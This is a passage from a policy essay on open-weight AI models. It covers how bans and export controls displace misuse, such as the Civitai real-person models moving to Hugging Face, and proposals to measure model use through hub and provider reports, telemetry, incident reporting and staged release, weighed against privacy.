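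Payment companies had been pressuring Civitai for some time. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site first banned several kinds of sexual content, stopped people from making money from depictions of real people, and made those depictions harder to find. It then lost its card processor, and from 23 May users could no longer pay by card for memberships or the site's currency, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

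Civitai also attributed the ban partly to new regulations in the United States and Europe. The timing makes it hard to tell whether any fall in activity that summer came from the ban, the loss of card payments, or users' fear of the regulations.

404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted, before anyone could observe the result, that the ban would significantly hamper the making of non-consensual AI pornography, "at least temporarily". Users had already begun to organise on the chat service Discord to save the models of real people, and Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removing them. Over 5,000 of the models later appeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

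Many other users moved to Tensor.Art, a similar site. In July, it also restricted pornographic models and models of celebrities, again because of payment companies, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*. Hugging Face's rules forbid sexual content made without consent, but Kamachee and colleagues write that some of the re-uploaded models stayed there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

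The 5,000 models amount to 10–15% of the number on Civitai before the ban, depending on which count is used. It would be a mistake to conclude that displacement was only 10–15%:

- The figure counts models, not use. If the people who saved them chose the most popular ones, 15% of the models might account for most of the demand.
- The ban did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.
- Some models went to other sites or to private collections that nobody counted.
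- People can make replacements. DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method from 2022, needs only three to five photographs of a person.

Displacement could also have been lower than the file count suggests. Civitai let people generate images on its website, while someone who finds an adapter on Hugging Face may still need to set up software to run it, so some casual users probably gave up.

The two hubs have records that could answer part of the question. Civitai could report how often people downloaded the 5,000 models in the months before the ban, and Hugging Face could report how often they did so afterwards. Those counts still wouldn't show how many images people made or how many victims there were. The searches from May 2026 can't provide the missing information, because there is no matching search from before the ban and the search terms were not specific to real people.

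### What export controls can reach

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that export controls can still work after developers lose control of published weights, "but only at the right chokepoints". The article opens with the example of a closed service, where the chokepoint was obvious. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

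For those two models, the order's share and reach were practically 100%, but it also cut off every legitimate user. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that access to Fable returned on 1 July with extra safeguards. In the meantime, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released in mid-June. US government evaluators said it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It is not known how many of Anthropic's customers switched to it or to another open-weight model.

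The US government couldn't disable GLM-5.2 with a letter, and its export rules have largely not restricted open weights. A January 2025 rule restricted exports of the weights of very large models but exempted open-weight models, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Commerce Department later said it would not enforce the rule.

Extending export controls to open weights would in practice mean restricting publication, since a public hub serves users in every country. Just Security points out that developers would have to check who their users were, which would end open access, and that the controls would do little about domestic misuse. Controls can also make use harder to track, and Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad restrictions may reduce "visibility into where models are actually going".

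China may restrict its own models first. In July 2026, Trivium China Podcast's *Kimi K3 Was So Good It Freaked Out Two Governments* discussed reports that Chinese regulators were talking to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about export controls, possibly including limits on sending weights abroad. A proposal for new controls followed. In *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, Thorbecke interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of models, not that it is doing so now. Export controls could be very effective for future Chinese releases, but they would not affect the Qwen and DeepSeek copies that people abroad already have.

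### The US exemption for open-weight models

In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary programme in which companies would submit advanced models for government review before release. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials told American AI companies that Chinese open-weight models would not be subject to this testing, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. American open-weight models are also exempt because the framework covers only closed models, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which also reports that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after release.

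The White House did not plan to publish the framework, so these accounts rely on people who had been briefed on it. The exemption may also be temporary. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reports that officials told the industry they were considering adding open-weight models.

Chinese developers have little incentive to join a voluntary American programme, which was a practical reason to leave them out. Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, told Axios that the programme "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a start-up association, and argues that the review should cover open-weight models.

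Testing a model's abilities doesn't require usage data, so the lack of that data can't justify the exemption. The government can also test Chinese open-weight models without their developers' help. Its evaluators tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and GLM-5.2 in July. Under the exemption, the government gives up a chance to test American open-weight models before release, when the developer could still decide not to publish the weights.

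Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) lists the other measures the administration has considered against Chinese models, and usage data matters more for those measures.

| Measure | Where it acts | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Making US companies liable for security breaches if they host Chinese models | Inference providers and cloud companies | Self-hosted copies and foreign hosts |
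| Putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, which would cut off US access without a licence | The supply of models to US users | Copies that users already have; derivatives under other names |
| An official advisory against using Chinese models | Users' own decisions | Anyone who ignores it |

The relevant share depends on what the government wants to prevent. A self-hosted copy that runs offline is not much of a problem if the concern is customers' data reaching China, but self-hosted copies may be the largest gap if the concern is crime. National Law Review put Chinese models at about 61% of OpenRouter's tokens in mid-2026, which suggests that making hosts liable could disrupt many ordinary customers. The figure does not show how much crime that liability would stop.

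A ban on Chinese models would also have to define which models count as Chinese. Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban would apply to a model that an American start-up had improved, or to a derivative hosted in Europe. Methods for tracing a model's origin can help answer this, but the ban would still have to specify how much of a model must be Chinese for it to apply.

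### Restricting weights or punishing misuse

The prospect of American restrictions led technology companies to publish a joint letter on 24 July 2026, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By early August it had 235 signatories, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, including Nvidia, Amazon and OpenAI. They argue that:

- Open-source software already supports most of the internet, and developers everywhere can study and improve it.
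- Closed models are not inherently safe, because outsiders may be unable to detect their failures.
- If attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models with similar abilities.

CBS News reports that the signatories accept that open-weight models have "real and distinct risks" but say that prohibition is the wrong response. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disagreed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and thought they were at least as likely to make it harder. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open-weight models and Anthropic sells access to closed ones.

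A ban would affect many businesses that have done nothing wrong. The Atlantic Council cites a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. The founders came from Y Combinator's own network, and Y Combinator published the result in a letter opposing restrictions, so the figure may not represent start-ups in general. But even if the true share were much lower, many businesses would be affected.

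These are good arguments against a general ban, but they don't rule out narrower measures. Hugging Face could delete a model built to make fake nude images of a particular woman without making it harder for a hospital to run Qwen. Supporters of targeted controls disagree about what to target. The Atlantic Council wants regulators and prosecutors to focus on "conduct, not code". *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) would leave less capable models open but keep the weights of the most capable ones off public sites, with regulators deciding which models belong in each tier.

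Punishing misuse burdens innocent users least, but somebody has to discover the misuse first. Discovery is realistic for abusive images that circulate, but much less so for a phishing email that nobody can trace to its author. Punishment also comes too late when an attack kills many people.

Toh and Jain's approach doesn't require data on use, because it applies before release. They note that researchers removed the safety training from one version of Llama 2 for less than $200, so a developer can't rely on it once the weights are public. But withholding weights also denies them to defenders, such as Hugging Face after the July break-in. Withholding them would do little good if a developer in another country published an equally capable model. Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, so the approach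 might also face a legal challenge in the United States.

Casper and colleagues are right that missing records make it harder to choose between intervention points, though a regulator may need only one more fact. Suppose the regulator has these rough ranges for a certain kind of abuse:

| Measure | Share | Reach | Displacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing models from a hub | 20–90% | 80% | 20–70% | 5–58% |
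| Monitoring by inference providers | 10–50% | 90% | 20–80% | 2–36% |

The ranges overlap, so either measure could be better. Suppose police examine the computers of people convicted of this abuse and find that fewer than 5% used an inference provider. If that holds for offenders in general, monitoring by providers can prevent at most 3.6% of the abuse, which is less than the lowest estimate for the hub. The regulator can then choose to intervene at the hub without knowing how many copies of the model exist or what most people do with them.

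## Whether better records are possible, and at what cost to privacy

Police can learn from seized computers whether offenders used an inference provider, but this is only one question about one kind of crime. To learn how people use open-weight models more generally, researchers would need other records. Companies already hold some of these but keep them private, and others would exist only if someone monitored people's own machines.

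### Unreported use and unobservable use

Use is unreported when a company or other organisation has a record of it but doesn't publish the record. It is unobservable when the only possible record is on a private person's machine, so outsiders would have to invade that person's privacy to see it.

| Channel | What someone already records | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from a hub | Requests, often with an account or internet address | Unreported, apart from totals |
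| Inference providers, routers and products | Token counts; sometimes text | Mostly unreported |
| An organisation's own servers | Whatever the organisation chooses to log | Unreported |
| Rented cloud machines | Hours and payments, but often not which model runs | Partly unreported |
| Home computers and phones | At most a local chat history and basic data for the runtime's maker | Mostly unobservable |
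| Copies that people share on a disk | Usually nothing | Unobservable |

Most of the missing information, by volume, probably exists but has not been reported. Fireworks claimed in July 2026 that it processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day. If people who run models at home each used 100,000 tokens a day, it would take more than 400 million of them to match that. The comparison is rough because someone who runs coding agents all day can use far more, but home users who only chat are unlikely to process as many tokens as the large providers.

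Misuse is probably distributed differently from ordinary use. The Internet Watch Foundation found that people who make sexual images of children warn one another against cloud services, which means much of that crime can't be observed until the images circulate. If every company opened its logs, researchers would learn a lot about ordinary use and its benefits, but much less about the most careful offenders.

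### Closed developers keep logs but publish little

Developers of closed models can see how people use them, but that helps outside researchers only if the developers publish the information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular assessment led by academics, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. Its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), found that companies were less open about their models' impact than about anything else. In 2024 they scored 15% on average for downstream impact, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025).

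The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025), scored 13 companies. They averaged 29% for impact and 25% for usage data, a new category. The impact average rose from 15%, but this doesn't show that companies became more open, because only one of the seven impact questions came from earlier editions. Across all 100 questions, the average score fell from 58 to 41. No company published detailed statistics on how much people used its main model.

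Closed developers scored only slightly higher than open ones on usage data. The eight companies whose main models are closed averaged about 28%, and the five whose main models are open-weight averaged 20%. Without Writer, which sells closed models to businesses, the closed group's average falls to 17%, and without IBM the open group's falls to 5%.

A company can score highly without the public knowing how people use its model. For some questions, a company can earn the point by saying that it lacks the information and naming whoever has it. IBM and Writer disclosed that they lack data from the businesses that deploy their models. OpenAI's one point out of five for usage data was for explaining how it keeps and deletes data.

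Open and closed models differ more for developers than for outside researchers, who usually can't see how people use either kind. But the developer of a closed model can study its users at any time, and a government that needs the data knows which company to ask.

Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in reporting how AI is used because it released findings from one million consumer conversations with Claude and an analysis of the economic tasks people use Claude for. Anthropic reports anonymised categories of use, so readers can see how common an activity is without seeing anyone's messages. Bommasani and colleagues note that software development and technical writing were especially common.

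A company with central logs can draw a random sample from all the conversations on its service. If a category makes up 10% of a million randomly chosen conversations, its share of the whole service is almost certainly within a tenth of a percentage point of that. Nobody has a complete list of conversations with an open-weight model, so nobody can draw a random sample from all of them. Even a million conversations from volunteers could give a badly wrong answer, because the volunteers may differ from other users.

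### Regular reports from hubs and inference providers

In a report requested by California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues suggest that companies that host models could periodically report how widely people and businesses use them. Hubs would count downloads, and inference providers would count requests or users. These reports would cover open-weight models without relying on their developers, who often have difficulty tracking that use.

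Reports like these could make far more use visible. If Fireworks' claims were right, OpenRouter covered at most about 3% of open-weight inference in late 2025, and a report from Fireworks alone could have increased the visible volume about thirtyfold.

The companies would need common rules for counting. When a router passes a request to an inference provider, both handle the same tokens, so adding their totals would count those tokens twice. When each company chooses its own method, totals can differ, as in the dispute over whether Qwen had 2 billion or 3 billion downloads. Even with good rules, the reports would leave out models that hospitals, companies and individuals run for themselves.

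Hugging Face already publishes monthly figures on coding agents that show both the value and the limits of aggregate reporting. They give each agent's share of requests and its share of users. In May 2026, Cursor's command-line tool made 15.4% of the requests but had only 7.0% of the users, which suggests heavy automated use by a fairly small group. Readers can learn this without any information about a particular person.

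Hugging Face publishes each agent's share of requests but not the total number. Claude Code's share rose from 6.4% in May to 23.9% in June, while the share from agents without a registered name fell from 59.8% to 37.7%. People may have used Claude Code more, or Hugging Face's software may have started to recognise requests that it had previously labelled "unknown". Outsiders can't tell which without the number of requests and an account of any changes in labelling.

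Some companies now voluntarily do part of what the California proposal recommended. Hugging Face published reports on its downloads in spring, summer and autumn 2026, and OpenRouter ranks models by tokens. Neither source shows how use is spread across the economy. The proposal was advice, and Bommasani and colleagues did not argue for any particular law. They also mention that a government agency could monitor the market instead, an option Britain's competition authority has begun to explore. Companies could then give the agency figures they would not want competitors to see.

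### Opening download logs to researchers

Hugging Face holds much better data than its public counter shows. According to its *Publisher Analytics*, the log it sells to publishers lists each request's time, country, and region or city, the software that made it, and whether it was a GET or HEAD request. The log replaces each username or internet address with a hash, a code that stands for the identity and that Hugging Face says nobody can reverse.

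With this log, a researcher could see that 15,000 monthly downloads came from one company's test pipeline, if the pipeline used a single account. They could also separate new downloads from checks on saved copies. But each publisher can buy the log only for its own models. Qwen's developers would not see who downloaded a repackager's version, and an independent researcher can't buy either log.

Researchers have had access to some internal data, including the once-a-day counts behind *Economies of Open Intelligence*. The study came with a dataset of weekly downloads, but it ends in August 2025, before Qwen's rapid growth in 2026, and the accompanying public dashboard uses the less precise public counts.

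Hugging Face could routinely give researchers this access without handing over the logs. Researchers could submit a program, Hugging Face could run it on its own servers, and staff could check that the results contained only totals before releasing them. This would help explain inconsistencies such as the fall in the number of models with at least 200 downloads, but it would not show what happened after a download.

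### Opt-in telemetry

The maker of a local runtime could ask people to share how they use models at home. Ollama may already collect request counts, but a fuller scheme could also cover what people use the models for, without revealing any one person's answer to the maker.

One method is randomised response. Imagine that a runtime asks whether someone used a model for role-play that day. The program secretly flips a coin. On heads, it sends the true answer. On tails, it flips again and sends "yes" or "no" at random. A "yes" therefore proves nothing about the person who sent it, but the maker can still estimate the true share s from the share of "yes" answers, y:

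y = s/2 + 1/4, so s = 2y − 1/2

If 40% of the answers are "yes", the true share is about 30%. With 10,000 participants, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

The method works much less well for rare misuse. If one user in 10,000 attempts fraud, the true share is 0.01%. Even with a million participants, the random answers would create a typical error of about 0.09 percentage points, nearly nine times the true share. A fraudster could also turn the program off or make it send false answers.

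People who opt in to telemetry may differ from those who refuse, as with surveys. Opt-in telemetry would be more useful for finding out which common tasks fail, or which models run too slowly on older laptops, than for estimating how many people do something harmful.

### Incident reports

Another approach is to record harm when it happens. Bommasani and colleagues describe four decisions in designing such a system: which events to report, what information to include, who must or may report, and who can see the results. NASA collects confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator, and the confidentiality gives people less reason to hide mistakes.

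If only developers had to report, the system would miss most incidents involving open-weight models, because the developers rarely hear about them. Hospitals, banks, police and hosting companies are more likely to see the harm, although they would often have to write "model unknown". Incident reporting suits accidents better than crimes, because a fraudster has no reason to file a report. A clinic that finds its model giving made-up drug doses knows which model it runs and wants the problem fixed. If five clinics report the same fine-tune, whoever collects the reports can warn others.

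Incident reports alone can't show which model is more dangerous. If one model has thirty reported incidents and another has ten, the first may just have more users. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that documented AI incidents are increasing, but any of three things could explain the rise: more incidents, more users or more willingness to report.

Incident reporting has the clearest legal basis of these proposals. Developers can use the EU AI Act's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to Tse and colleagues, the code requires developers of openly licensed general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and report serious incidents. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta had not signed the code when Wan and colleagues published their index. But the Act applies to any company that offers a model in the EU, and its penalties for these developers were due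 to start in August 2026.

Most of the millions of models on Hugging Face presumably fall outside the category of systemic risk. Someone who modifies a model can take on a developer's duties, but only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An anonymous uploader who removes a model's safeguards is unlikely to report the consequences.

The US standards agency NIST was still collecting ideas in 2026. It found repeated calls, in three workshops and a review of research, for more guidance on monitoring incidents and studying AI systems in real use (NIST, 2026).

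### Watching use before releasing the weights

A developer can keep a model on its own servers for a few months, watch how people use it, and then decide whether to publish the weights. This form of staged release gives an open-weight developer some of the same information that a closed developer gets, but only until the weights are published.

Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, endorsed this approach in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes giving the public monitored access before full release, partly to look for patterns of misuse. It also describes an intermediate stage in which people can fine-tune a model on the company's servers with their own data and training methods, while the company can still monitor them and revoke their access.

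Casper and colleagues argue that a developer who uses fine-tuning access to observe realistic misuse will usually not want to block harmful training data. Malicious users would then have little reason to disguise their activity. This seems too optimistic about offenders who fear that the developer will report them to the police. They can also wait for the weights if they expect a public release soon.

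A trial of a monitored version could miss fraudsters who wait for the weights. If one in 10,000 users would attempt fraud and 50,000 people try the monitored version, the developer should expect five attempts, and the chance of seeing none is less than 1%. But if nine in ten fraudsters wait for the weights, the expected number falls to 0.5, and the chance of seeing none rises to about 61%. Seeing no fraud in the trial would then be weak evidence that the model was safe to release.

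A developer could also put most of a model on users' machines and keep a few layers on its own server. The model could not answer without contacting the server, so the developer could count requests. Casper and colleagues point out that the constant communication slows the model, and that attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. They treat this arrangement as a possible step towards open release, and the record would stop once the developer published the remaining layers.

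Some developers already release models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. But Thinking Machines justified releasing its Inkling models with safety tests by its own staff and four outside organisations, rather than with evidence from a period of public use. It also had not yet decided what evidence should be enough to move from one stage to the next. Without a preset rule, a developer under commercial pressure could treat almost any result as a reason to continue.

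### Indirect signals

Tse and colleagues suggest that developers who can't see how people use their models can gather evidence by studying abuse of similar closed models, examining altered versions that people upload to hubs, and sharing warnings about incidents with other companies.

These signals are better at showing what kinds of misuse occur than how much. If a closed developer reports that criminals are using its model to fake invoices, an open-weight developer can test whether its own model does the task equally well. If many new fine-tunes for cloning voices appear on a hub, banks can prepare for fake phone calls. But neither signal shows how many people are committing fraud with a model on their own computers, and an offender with a new method may not appear in any of these sources.

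Developers can start on much of this without a new law. Anthropic and Google already publish cases of misuse, and anyone can inspect the files on a public hub. Sharing warnings takes more cooperation, since a company may not want its competitors to know that criminals use its product. Tse and colleagues cite Meta as acknowledging that the monitoring of open-weight models is still underdeveloped.

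### The privacy objection

All of these proposals could bring more scrutiny of people who have done nothing wrong. The objection to monitoring local use has four premises:

1. One of the benefits of running a model locally is that no company keeps a record of what the user asks.
2. Monitoring local use would take away some of that benefit.
3. The people whose misuse matters most can turn the monitoring off.
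4. Companies, governments and thieves can abuse the records.

It follows that monitoring would cost innocent users a lot and reveal little about dangerous ones.

There are strong reasons to keep some use of open-weight models private. Tse and colleagues list private and offline use among the models' benefits, for instance when sensitive data can't leave a particular building. A lawyer may want help with a client's confession, and a teenager may have a question about sexuality that would be dangerous to ask in some countries. Telemetry would also be an unreliable record, because anyone can edit open-source software to remove it. And records could be abused. Mali's intelligence service has a platform that can produce a dossier on any phone number, and a database of people's private questions to AI models would be valuable to such an agency.

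A government could make monitoring compulsory and punish people who turned it off. But it would have to inspect private computers to enforce that rule, and offenders could still use a machine that never went online. The objection therefore holds against general monitoring of home use.

The privacy objection is much weaker against publishing totals from records that companies already have. An inference provider has to count tokens to bill its customers, so publishing a quarterly total for each model adds no new surveillance. Bommasani and colleagues argue that most of the information they want companies to disclose doesn't threaten anyone's privacy, though they accept that detailed usage data could.

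Sampling can reduce the intrusion further when researchers want to know what people use models for. A provider could choose 10,000 requests at random, have software assign each to a broad topic, and immediately delete its copy of the text. Each topic's estimated share would be within about one percentage point of its true share, apart from labelling mistakes, even if the provider handled billions of requests. DuckDuckGo handles a sample of Duck.ai messages in much this way.

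Totals can still expose people when the groups are small. If a report shows one user in a small town asking about HIV treatment, the neighbours may guess who it is. Comparing two reports may also reveal a person's use, for example if the number of users falls from 12 to 11 in the month that person moves away. Providers can reduce these risks by merging small groups and rounding the figures, but they then lose detail about rare uses, including rare crimes.

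Collecting too much could also make the records less representative. If an inference provider handles 60% of a model's use and publishes only token counts, most customers have little reason to leave. If it starts keeping their prompts for researchers, and customers responsible for a third of that use move to their own machines, the provider's share falls to 40%. Researchers would have more detailed records of a smaller share of use, and the customers who left would probably be those with the most sensitive questions.
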